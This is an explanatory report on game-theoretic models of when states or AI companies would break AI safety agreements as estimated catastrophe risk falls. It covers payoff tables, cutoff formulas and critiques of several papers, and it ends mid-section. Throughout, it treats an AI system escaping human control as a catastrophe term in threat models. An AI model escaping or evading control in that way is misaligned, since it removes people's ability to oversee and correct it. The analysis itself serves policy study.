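# Thresholds of residual risk below which parties may defect from AI safety agreements

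## Residual risk, AI safety agreements and what counts as defecting

An AI safety agreement is a commitment between states or companies, binding or not, to limit, slow or condition the development of advanced AI. Such an agreement could hold without courts or sanctions if each party feared a catastrophe that would strike it along with everyone else. Suppose two rival states halt their most dangerous AI development because both governments think continuing would carry a 30 per cent chance of disaster, for instance through a system that escapes human control. Researchers make progress on safety during the halt, and after some years both governments put the chance at 5 per cent. Neither has cheated, but one begins to wonder whether a 5 per cent chance of disaster is worth accepting to be first with a technology that could settle the balance of power.

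A party's defection cutoff is the level of estimated risk below which it expects to gain by breaking the agreement. If the wavering government resumes work, its cutoff lies between 5 and 30 per cent. People in other countries, who would share the disaster but perhaps few of the benefits, may well find a 5 per cent risk intolerable.

### Risk depends on what the parties do

Residual risk is the probability of catastrophe that remains after the safeguards available at the time are applied. A single figure for it means little without a description of how the parties are behaving. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a related point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and societies choose to do, and so rejects the comparison of AI development to a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

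Some risk remains even when every party complies, because existing systems can still fail or be obtained by people who would misuse them, and countries outside the agreement can continue development. If one party defects and the others keep complying, the risk is that of a single project, which may take some care because it has a lead, or very little because it is hiding from inspectors. In an open race, all parties develop at full speed and have reason to skimp on precautions. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn of a race to the bottom on safety practices, as well as the older dangers that a rival wins or that the rivalry ends in war.

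Only the risks of a breakout and of a race can deter defection, and only to the extent that they exceed the risk under compliance. If a lone breakout carries a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe and the halt, with its leaks, carries 4 per cent, the world is in serious danger either way, but the party that breaks out adds just one percentage point to that danger. Discussions that quote a single "probability of doom" for compliance, breakout and race hide this difference.

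A party also acts on its estimate of the risk, which can fall faster than the risk does. Rendall and his co-authors fear that apparent success in aligning AI (getting it to pursue the goals its makers intend) could make governments and companies complacent. They compare this with how decades without nuclear war have led states to behave as if deterrence will work forever.

### Ways of defecting

Defection means breaking the agreement's limits, covertly or openly, to gain an advantage over the other parties. A covert violation, such as a hidden training run, lets the violator work without competition until the others discover it. During this period, called the detection lag, the violator faces the risk of a lone breakout. An open withdrawal gives no such head start because the other parties can restart their own programmes at once, so a government that announces its exit faces the risk of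 an open race. Withdrawal under an exit clause may be lawful, but it still counts as defection if the party leaves to get ahead.

Stretching the rules is harder to identify, because the party stays within the agreement but interprets its terms loosely enough to regain some of the advantage it gave up. A possible example involves a voluntary pledge that Anthropic, and then its competitor OpenAI, made in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that the companies let evaluators in but don't give them the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect. That reason is respectable and not obviously a bid for advantage. But a company with a capability to conceal would give the same reason, and an outsider could hardly tell the difference.

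The defection cutoff differs from the tolerable-risk limit, which is the level of risk that a regulator or a society declares acceptable. The limit is a norm that people can debate and change by decision, whereas the cutoff depends on one party's incentives, regardless of whether anyone approves. If a regulator tolerates a risk of one in ten thousand and a government's cutoff is one in six, the government expects to gain from an act that the regulator would forbid whenever the estimated risk falls between those figures.

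### How falling risk turns one game into another

Game theorists call a combination of choices an equilibrium when no party gains by changing its own choice alone. An agreement that is an equilibrium needs no enforcer, because self-interest keeps each party in as long as the others stay. Whether the two states' halt is an equilibrium depends on the risk, as a small model can show.

In this example, states A and B each choose between keeping the halt and racing. Both score 0 if they both keep the halt. A state that wins the race safely scores +10, and its rival scores −10. A catastrophe scores −50 for both, whoever causes it. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The scores are invented, and only their proportions matter.

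At a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe, a state that races alone has a 70 per cent chance of +10 and a 30 per cent chance of −50, an average of 7 − 15 = −8. The state that kept the halt gets −10 or −50 with the same probabilities, an average of −22. If both race, the chances of winning and losing cancel out, leaving only the risk of catastrophe, which averages −15 for each state. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

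| 30 per cent risk | B keeps the halt | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the halt** | 0, 0 | −22, −8 |
| **A races** | −8, −22 | −15, −15 |

This is a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, in which each state does best to match the other's choice. If B keeps the halt, A scores 0 by keeping it too and −8 by racing. If B races, A scores −15 by racing and −22 by keeping the halt. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, but both states prefer restraint, so each needs assurance that the other will keep the halt. With these scores, A should keep the halt if it thinks B is at least 47 per cent likely to do the same.

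If the risk falls to 5 per cent and the other numbers stay the same, a state that races alone gets 9.5 − 2.5 = 7, and the state left behind gets −12.

| 5 per cent risk | B keeps the halt | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the halt** | 0, 0 | −12, 7 |
| **A races** | 7, −12 | −2.5, −2.5 |

The result is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whether B keeps the halt (7 against 0) or races (−2.5 against −12). The same holds for B, so mutual racing is the only equilibrium, although both states would prefer a mutual halt. Assurance no longer helps, because a state that was certain its rival would keep the halt would still gain by racing.

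With these scores, the game stops being a stag hunt when the risk falls to one in six, about 17 per cent. At 20 per cent it is still a stag hunt, but A does better by keeping the halt only if it is 80 per cent sure that B will too, up from 47 per cent before. A halt between states that half trust each other could therefore fail even though both would still prefer to keep it.

Both tables assign the same risk to a lone breakout and to an open race, and the results depend on that assumption. If a lone breakout instead carries a 5 per cent risk and an open race 25 per cent, the state left behind does slightly worse by joining the race (−12.5) than by sitting still (−12). This is a third game, known as chicken, in which the defector can expect its rival to hold back because of the danger of a race. The tables also leave out inspections and penalties, which the drafters of a treaty would add to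 change the payoffs.

### The agreements that existed at the end of 2026

In early December 2026, the best-known arrangements between AI companies, and between the United States and China, were a voluntary accord on safety controls, a diplomatic dialogue and a series of public endorsements. None of them capped the development of advanced AI.

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document that sets out four layers of safeguards. The companies are to control and monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that these controls work, have an outside auditor or evaluator check them again,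 and have a board committee oversee the whole process. The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

None of those four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, so a signatory could double the speed of its next training run without breaking any promise. It could defect only by neglecting its controls, and the wording on those is open to interpretation because, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the accord appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method.

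There is even less between the two leading AI powers. After a summit in Washington in September, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out the two official texts side by side, which commit the parties to little beyond talks. When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, officials had not settled the details of the incident channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of it.

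The Shenzhen meeting did produce one thing that resembles a limit. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The reported agreement covers the use of AI in war, not its development. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent as saying that competition for AI supremacy would continue. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

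AI companies have endorsed much more in public statements than in anything they have signed. In July 2026, in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, which means keeping capability within what safety knowledge can handle. They argued that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone. On 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. According to Berkowitz in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

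In his second essay, of 30 November, Amodei calls for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the proposed terms, which include letting regulators block training runs and requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to build its successors. Anthropic has voluntarily postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It has also adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period, which Häggström (2026) dismisses as hopelessly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Amodei presents these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Dropping them would disappoint people but would not be defecting, because no other company has promised anything in return.

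On the same day, OpenAI's leaders argued for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans, with proof of safeguards before each new threshold. But Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, observes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

A company would want rules that bind everyone in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, so these appeals do not show which game the companies are in. In a stag hunt, the company would cooperate if it were sure its rivals would, and the rules provide that assurance. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would defect without the rules and knows that the others would too. Amodei holds that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first, and thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause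 that included all the relevant parties. If he said yes, that would show he prefers a general pause to a general race, as players in both games do. It would not show whether Anthropic would still hold back once all the others had stopped.

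## The level of risk at which defecting pays

Whether a party would hold back once all the others had stopped depends on how much it values winning, how likely it is to win if it breaks the agreement first, and how likely the resulting race is to end in catastrophe. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last of three papers on AI chips with built-in compliance checks, combines these quantities in a model simple enough to solve by hand. The solution is a formula for the level of risk below which a party would defect.

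### A formula for the cutoff

Two states have an agreement, and each is privately considering whether to break it. Aarne and Petrie measure payoffs relative to mutual compliance, which they value at 1. Winning the race, which means gaining a decisive technological lead without a catastrophe, is worth U. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are each worth 0. Aarne and Petrie assume that a defector starts in secret and that its rival abandons the agreement on finding out, so every defection ends in an open race. That race ends in catastrophe with probability p. If it doesn't, the state that defected first wins with probability q.

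The defector collects U only if the race avoids catastrophe and the defector then wins. Every other outcome is worth nothing to it. Its expected payoff is therefore U(1 − p)q, and defecting pays when

U(1 − p)q > 1.

Solving for p gives the level of risk at which the state is indifferent:

cutoff = 1 − 1/(Uq).

The table shows the cutoff for a state that values winning at 1.5, half as much again as compliance.

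| Defector's chance of winning (q) | Uq | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.35 | 26 per cent |
| 0.74 | 1.11 | 10 per cent |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | none |

In the last row, defecting would exchange a guaranteed 1 for a gamble worth 0.9 even if AI were perfectly safe, so no fall in risk can make the state break the agreement. A cutoff exists only if Uq is greater than 1.

The chance of winning, q, depends heavily on the detection lag. Aarne and Petrie estimate that q stays near 0.5 if the other side discovers a violation quickly, because the two sides then start almost level. A long lag could push q much higher. If q is exactly 0.5, a state has a cutoff only if it values winning more than twice as highly as compliance. Two agreements with the same rules can therefore have very different cutoffs if one has inspectors who detect violations faster.

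The same formula applies to the halt between states A and B in the earlier example. If their scores are rescaled so that catastrophe is 0 and mutual restraint is 1, a win is worth 1.2. A state that races alone is sure to win unless catastrophe strikes, so q is 1 and the cutoff is 1 − 1/1.2, or one in six, as before.

Aarne and Petrie also offer an incorrect shortcut, that cooperation is stable for any value of q if p exceeds 1/U. An agreement is hardest to sustain when a defector is certain to win, and setting q to 1 in their inequality gives a cutoff of 1 − 1/U. The two cutoffs are equal only when U is 2. The shortcut is stricter than necessary for smaller prizes, but for larger ones some agreements that meet it would fail. If U is 4, the shortcut gives a cutoff of 25 per cent and the inequality gives 75 per cent. At a race risk of 40 per cent, a defector with a 90 per cent chance of winning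 would then expect 4 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 2.16, more than double the value of complying. The shortcut also implies that a bigger prize makes an agreement easier to keep, which can't be right. The mistake doesn't affect their worked example, which uses the inequality itself.

### How large the cutoff might be

That example assumes that both states value winning at no more than 1.5 and put the risk of a race at 10 per cent or more. The agreement then holds as long as a defector's chance of winning stays below 0.74. Aarne and Petrie think that inspections backed by their proposed chips could keep that chance below 0.74.

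The answer is sensitive to U, as the paper acknowledges. If U is 2 and the race risk stays at 10 per cent, defecting pays for a state with a 56 per cent chance of winning. The risk would have to rise to about a third before the state again needed three-to-one odds of winning. The paper's figure of 1.5 is a compromise between two kinds of state. For a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their quantity, U would be between 2 and 10, depending on the share it expected to hold under the agreement. For a state content with its present position, U would be near 1. The paper doesn't measure what any actual government wants, and the result varies widely across this range. With q at 0.9, defecting doesn't pay at any level of risk if U is 1, but it pays at any risk below 89 per cent if U is 10.

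Aarne and Petrie start their estimate of the risk from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They double this figure because the answers allowed for the possibility that states would coordinate, and probably left out wars that an AI rivalry might cause. They also set aside low estimates of risk, arguing that states which saw little danger would be unlikely to negotiate an agreement. That is sensible for predicting whether states will sign, but it doesn't cover an agreement signed when the danger looked high and still in force once the danger looks low. In their example, a state with q at 0.74 is already at its cutoff, and any further progress on safety would take it past that point.

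But progress on safety may not lower p as much as expected, because p covers more than AI escaping human control. Aarne and Petrie also count catastrophic misuse and war between the racing powers. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything) would invite war, since a state that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack its rival's data centres and chip factories first. Rendall and colleagues are less sure. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. But they think either might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, rather than let the other gain a decisive advantage.

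Suppose a race carries a 20 per cent chance of losing control and a separate 8 per cent chance of a catastrophic war, for a total of about 26 per cent. If researchers cut the first figure to 2 per cent, the total falls only to about 10 per cent. A state with a cutoff of 9 per cent would still keep the agreement, mainly because it fears war.

### When defeat is survivable and compliance is not safe

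Aarne and Petrie say the model's most doubtful assumption is that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe. States would presumably rather be at the mercy of other humans than be destroyed by AI. Aarne and Petrie say that accounting for this preference could make defecting more tempting, particularly when the risk is low, but they don't calculate by how much.

The calculation needs one more term, which is not in their paper. If a state that loses the race without a catastrophe still gets L, somewhere between 0 and 1, then

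cutoff = 1 − 1/(qU + (1 − q)L).

The state with U = 1.5 and q = 0.6 had no cutoff when defeat was worth nothing. If defeat is worth 0.5, the state's gamble is worth 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 before accounting for the risk of catastrophe, and its cutoff is about 9 per cent.

Those values of U and L describe a rivalry in which the winner gains exactly what the loser gives up, so any advantage over an even chance produces a cutoff. A defector with a 55 per cent chance of winning would have a cutoff of nearly 5 per cent. The result that fairly quick detection can remove the cutoff altogether therefore depends on governments seeing defeat as almost as bad as extinction. Some may, but a government that expects to survive defeat as a junior partner won't.

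A second addition, also absent from the paper, concerns the agreement itself. Aarne and Petrie treat compliance as free of risk. If instead a risk r remains while everyone complies, compliance is worth 1 − r, and

cutoff = 1 − (1 − r)/(qU + (1 − q)L).

With no risk under the agreement, a state with U at 1.5, q at 0.9 and defeat worth nothing has a cutoff of 26 per cent. If the agreement leaves a 10 per cent risk in place, the cutoff rises to 33 per cent, because the state gives up less by leaving. The state is comparing its chance of surviving a race with its chance of surviving under the agreement. If a race carries a 5 per cent risk and compliance a 4 per cent risk, defecting pays once the gamble, leaving catastrophe aside, is worth just over 1 per cent more than the status quo. An agreement that leaves more risk in place is therefore easier to abandon as well as less useful.

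All these versions treat p as fixed, but a defector can partly choose it. As Aarne and Petrie note, a state that was almost certain to win could use some of its lead to slow down and take precautions until defecting became attractive again. A high initial risk therefore protects an agreement less than the formula suggests if inspectors are slow enough to let a defector build a long lead.

### Agreements to go slowly

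Some proposed agreements would slow development without stopping it. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models countries’ choice of pace. In the model, one of two countries is certain to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for humans at most tasks of economic or military importance. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that neglects precautions. The first to reach AGI receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

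Countries that move at the same pace each have an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. By accelerating alone, a country therefore raises its chance from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain of 0.5 − x, and each unit of that gain is worth the difference between the two prizes. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

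When c is the larger side, it becomes a coordination game with the structure of a stag hunt.

Abraham and her co-authors treat c as a single quantity. If c is read as the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the damage, their condition becomes a cutoff for that probability. With invented values of 10 for A, 2 for B and 0.2 for x, accelerating alone brings an expected gain of 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. The cutoff is 2.4/40, or 6 per cent, if the damage is 40, and 3 per cent if it is 80. Worse catastrophes also lower the cutoff in Aarne and Petrie's model, because they widen the distance between catastrophe, set at 0, and compliance, set at 1, which brings the relative value of winning, U, closer to 1.

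In the version above, the countries choose once and can't react. Abraham and colleagues also let them choose again in every round until AGI arrives, with some income from ordinary AI in the meantime. A country that sees its rival accelerate can then accelerate permanently, which limits the defector's head start to one round. The length of a round represents the detection lag. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any round, and the countries earn the same income at either pace until then, the gain in the example shrinks from 2.4 to 0.24 and the cutoff from 6 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

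Income earned before AGI is built can undo much of this. If accelerating alone earns 1 extra in the round before the rival reacts, the cutoff rises back to nearly 3 per cent. That seems a realistic worry for companies, whose faster models attract customers long before anyone builds AGI. If moving carefully earned more, the cutoff would fall, and cooperation could survive even where a single choice would be a prisoner's dilemma.

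Katzke and Futerman reach a more optimistic conclusion. They call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma. In their illustration, a state scores 10 if both states hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if only the other races. (Their table reverses the usual order of the 2 and the 0, but the meaning is clear from the text.) They accept the premises of people who favour racing, and argue that if the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it could start a war. The race could also produce a system that no army could stop if it escaped control, or put so much power in a few hands that democracy would not survive at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that neither state would build superintelligence if it believed the other would not.

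They hold that a "non-negligible probability" of these dangers is enough, but under the cutoff formula the probability must exceed the state's cutoff. A 10 per cent risk is far from negligible, but it would not restrain a state whose cutoff was 26 per cent. Their conclusion depends more on a premise from defensive realism, a school of international relations, that states seek survival and do not seek dominance for its own sake. Such a state values winning little more than the status quo, so U is close to 1 and the state has a very low cutoff or none at all, provided it trusts the agreement to keep it safe. The dispute over whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma is therefore largely about what governments want from victory, and none of these models settles that.

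Even a state that wants only to survive may break out if it distrusts its rival. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States puts the chance of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10 per cent. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than a catastrophe. A government that cares only about survival therefore builds. In the formula, U and q are both 1 and the risk of disaster from complying is 20 per cent, so the cutoff is 20 per cent, the same as the chance that the rival goes ahead.

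### The objection that a shared catastrophe cancels out

If the rival is certain to go ahead, the danger of catastrophe may stop restraining anyone. Building on that case, the finance scholar Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of a catastrophe makes no difference to a race if everyone would suffer it alike. This contradicts the common assumption that a large enough catastrophe would make rivals cautious.

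Tan's model has two players at the end of a race, each able to deploy AGI. The first to deploy spends I on the project. With probability 1 − p the AGI works and the leader wins a prize, V. With probability p it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. If the follower's share of the prize is close to zero, as Tan expects, the payoffs are

leader: (1 − p)V − pD − I

follower: −pD.

The follower gets nothing if the AGI works and suffers the full catastrophe if it doesn't. The term pD appears in both the leader's and the follower's payoffs, so it cancels when a player compares them. The player therefore prefers to lead whenever (1 − p)V is greater than I, whatever the value of D.

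If the prize is 10, the project costs 1, and there is a 30 per cent risk of a catastrophe that costs 50, the leader expects a payoff of 7 − 15 − 1 = −9 and the follower expects −15. A rational player therefore deploys first, although it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed. If the catastrophe costs 500, the payoffs fall to −144 and −150, but leading is still better by 6.

Tan calls the range of prizes that produces this behaviour the "suicide region". A player in this region would not deploy if it were alone, but deploys first because it has a rival. With a catastrophe of size 50, the region covers prizes from about 1.4 to 23, and with one of size 500, the upper end rises to about 216. A worse catastrophe therefore enlarges the region but does not make anyone more careful. According to a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Washington and Beijing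 are already in the region, and ignoring the danger is the rational move.

The danger can even speed up the race. If one player believes its own system carries a 25 per cent risk and its rival's 30 per cent, it has an additional reason to deploy first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. This premium equals 5 per cent of D, or 2.5 when D is 50 and 25 when D is 500. For similar reasons, Tan expects a limited AI disaster, a "warning shot", to do little by itself to slow the race, since it would change the players' view of D but not the prize.

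The algebra is sound, so the objection depends on its premises. One is that the winner takes nearly everything. In the model, giving the follower half the prize would remove the incentive to deploy first, which is why Tan recommends sharing it. Another is that the catastrophe is equally likely and equally bad whoever deploys. Extinction would be equally bad for both, but the likelihoods could differ. Suppose the player in the example thought that its rival would run a 25 per cent risk by going first, while its own hurried deployment would run 30 per cent. A catastrophe of 500 would then make following better by 19. This is the saviour premium in reverse, and it should influence a party that knows it has cut corners.

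### Whether someone will deploy anyway

For agreements, the most important premise of Tan's model is that someone is about to deploy. A player can lead or follow, but has no option that preserves the status quo.

In Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence, a state that holds its fire keeps the peace, so the harm from a nuclear war counts fully against a first strike and raises the gain needed to justify one. Tan argues that AGI is different because waiting protects nobody. But two parties that are keeping an agreement are in the same position as the nuclear states. If one of them holds back, nobody deploys and the status quo continues, so the harm from a catastrophe counts fully against defecting.

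Tan contrasts the paper's own subject, a race in which the rival's acceleration is "the default", with the choice that Abraham and her colleagues study, which comes before the race begins. But their payoffs cover both cases. If the rival keeps to the baseline pace, a country incurs the cost c only by accelerating, so c can deter it. If the rival accelerates, the country incurs c either way, so accelerating is better however large c is. This second result depends on their assumption that a second accelerating country adds nothing to the danger. They acknowledge that the game would change if it did, and a country might then prefer to keep to the baseline pace while its rival accelerates.

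Most real governments would be neither certain that a rival will deploy nor certain that it won't. Tan's model extends easily to cover them, though Tan does not take this step. Let z be the probability that the rival deploys if the party holds back, and let the status quo be worth 0. Holding back now costs zpD on average, and the party prefers to deploy first when

(1 − p)V − I > (1 − z)pD.

The catastrophe term drops out of this condition only if z is exactly 1. The table gives the cutoffs for a prize of 10 and a project cost of 1.

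| Chance that the rival deploys anyway (z) | Cutoff if catastrophe costs 50 | Cutoff if catastrophe costs 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 26 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 45 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 90 per cent | 90 per cent |

In every row but the last, a worse catastrophe greatly lowers the cutoff. Even a party that thinks its rival is 80 per cent likely to deploy will hold back at a risk of 10 per cent if the catastrophe is bad enough. Tan's result is therefore correct for a race that nobody expects to stop, but not for an agreement that the parties are still keeping. If a warning shot, such as an accident, convinced two governments that a catastrophe would be ten times worse than they had thought, both would have a stronger reason to keep an existing agreement, but it would do little to halt a race that both considered unstoppable.

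The table also partly supports the objection. With the catastrophe set at 50, a party that trusts its rival completely defects when the risk falls below 15 per cent, but one that thinks its rival is as likely as not to deploy defects below 26 per cent. At a risk of 20 per cent, an agreement could therefore collapse without any progress on safety, only because the parties had begun to suspect each other.

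Tan notes that the cancellation still occurs with many players. Distrust also accumulates as the number of parties to an agreement grows, because each party must trust all the others at once. If a party has five partners and thinks each is 90 per cent likely to comply, independently of the others, it faces a 41 per cent chance that at least one will deploy. With a catastrophe of 50, that chance alone raises its cutoff from 15 to about 23 per cent.

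Whether the United States and China are already in Tan's race is open to dispute. Tan assumes they are, but Rendall and his co-authors write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and Abraham and her colleagues mention signs that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. But a party acts on what it believes about its rival, and the belief in a race is well established in Washington. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. An American government convinced that China will deploy regardless has the high cutoff in the table's lower rows, even if it is mistaken. Once it acts on that conviction, Beijing has good reason to believe the same of the United States.

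Reliable monitoring could lower z, and on this point Tan comes close to the models that the objection seemed to overturn. If a party can see that its rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, it can again weigh the prize against the danger as if it had no rival. Tan expects this to change when one side is close to finishing, because the other might then rush out an unsafe system to avoid defeat. On that reasoning, an agreement that stops all parties well short of a deployable system is easier to sustain than one that lets them finish and relies on them to wait before deploying.

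## Why parties have different cutoffs and which defects first

The parties to an agreement will rarely share one cutoff. Suppose three states have halted development and their cutoffs are 25, 10 and 4 per cent. If the state at 25 per cent has few chips and few researchers, the other two may stay in the agreement after it leaves. The agreement then lasts until the estimated risk falls to 10 per cent. How long it lasts depends on the highest cutoff among the parties whose exit would break it, so it would last no longer if the third state's cutoff were even lower than 4 per cent.

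The basic formula already lets parties differ in how much they value winning and in their chances of winning, but it treats one party at a time. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) puts a frontrunner and a laggard into the same game and works out when each would rather pause.

### A frontrunner and a laggard

A preprint that has not been peer reviewed models two states that each choose once between pausing and racing to superintelligence. A state that pauses takes every precaution. If a state races and finishes first, its system has a 15 per cent chance of escaping control and ruining both countries.

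Four quantities determine the choice. The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead in computing power, research and wealth. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. C is the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win, so C = 2 means a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. Uncertainty, σ, measures how loosely capability determines who wins.

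If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the capability gap. With σ at 0.1, its chance of winning is 50 per cent when the states are level and 88 per cent when the gap is 0.2. Precautions take time, so a state that races gains a capability bonus equal to the safety it gives up, here 0.15. If the states start level and only one races, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 82 per cent.

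A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C. Let p be the risk that a racing winner runs and m a state's chance of losing if both states do the same thing. If its rival pauses, a state does better to pause as well when

C ≥ (W/p)(1 − e^(−p/σ))m − 1.

If its rival races, it does better to pause only when

C ≥ ((1 − p)W/p)(e^(p/σ) − 1)m − 1.

Both expressions rise with m, because a state that expects to lose has the most to gain from extra speed. Applying both to each state gives four thresholds. The table shows the cost of catastrophe at which each state pauses when the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1.

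| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either state, no gap | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Frontrunner, gap of 0.2 | any C | 1.4 |
| Laggard, gap of 0.2 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four outcomes. When the states are level and C is below 1.6, both race whatever the other does (Preemption). When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to match the other, as in a stag hunt (Trust). Above 8.9, each would pause even if its rival raced (Safe Harmony).

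With a gap of 0.2, a different outcome replaces the middle one. If C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the laggard races, but the frontrunner pauses regardless of what the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway and does not want to risk a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion. Above 3.6, the laggard pauses too, and mutual pause is the only equilibrium.

The Trust outcome can be fragile. Suppose two states are level and C is 2. If its rival pauses, a state expects 0.5 from pausing and 0.45 from racing, so pausing is slightly better. If its rival races, it expects −0.06 from pausing and 0.13 from racing. Each state should therefore pause only if it is at least 79 per cent sure the other will. Critics of a moratorium who warn that an American pause would hand the lead to China are describing the case where the rival races, shown in the right-hand column of the table.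 They have a point there, because the catastrophe must be far worse to justify a unilateral pause than a mutual one.

Less rivalry or more uncertainty makes pausing easier. If W falls to 0.7, or σ doubles to 0.2, the threshold for two evenly matched states that trust each other drops from 1.6 to about 0.8. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. But in their equations one of the two states always wins, so σ works more like luck. Representing doubt about feasibility would require a third outcome in which neither state succeeds.

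### From the cost of a catastrophe to a cutoff for risk

Roussel and colleagues hold the risk of racing at 15 per cent and ask how bad a catastrophe must be to restrain a state. To find a defection cutoff, one can instead fix C and ask how far the risk must fall before a state defects. With C at 2, and W and σ as in the table, two level states each have a cutoff of about 11 per cent. If one of them leads by 0.2, the laggard's cutoff is about 27 per cent and the frontrunner has none. The two states want the same things and fear the catastrophe equally, so the laggard would defect at a much higher risk than a state with an equal rival only because it is behind.

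These cutoffs depend on the assumption that a safer race is also a slower one. At a risk of 5 per cent, the racing bonus is only 0.05, and a state that races alone from a level start wins 62 per cent of the time instead of 82 per cent. As the risk approaches zero, so does the advantage from racing. A state that starts level with its rival and puts C at 4 or more therefore never defects, however safe racing becomes.

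That is a fair description of a developer that lowers its risk by testing for longer, but a poor one of research that makes AI safer without slowing anyone down. The parties to a halt presumably hope the halt will produce such research. If it lowered the risk and left the bonus at 0.15, every level state would have a cutoff.

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Cutoff if safety costs speed | Cutoff if safety costs no speed |
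|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 per cent | 13 per cent |
| 3 | 5 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 5 | none | 6 per cent |
| 10 | none | 4 per cent |

Roussel and colleagues are hopeful because they think governments' perception of C is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, as well as opinion polls and the safety institutes that several governments have since founded. All of this shows growing concern, but people can become more concerned because a catastrophe seems worse or because it seems more likely, and only the first is a rise in C. A few years of good safety research could reverse the second, and the perceived risk would then fall towards 6 per cent, the cutoff for a state with C at 5.

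### When laggards gamble

In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team in a race chooses any level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner then avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. All teams have the same enmity towards one another, e, which measures how much they mind losing. At e = 1, teams consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

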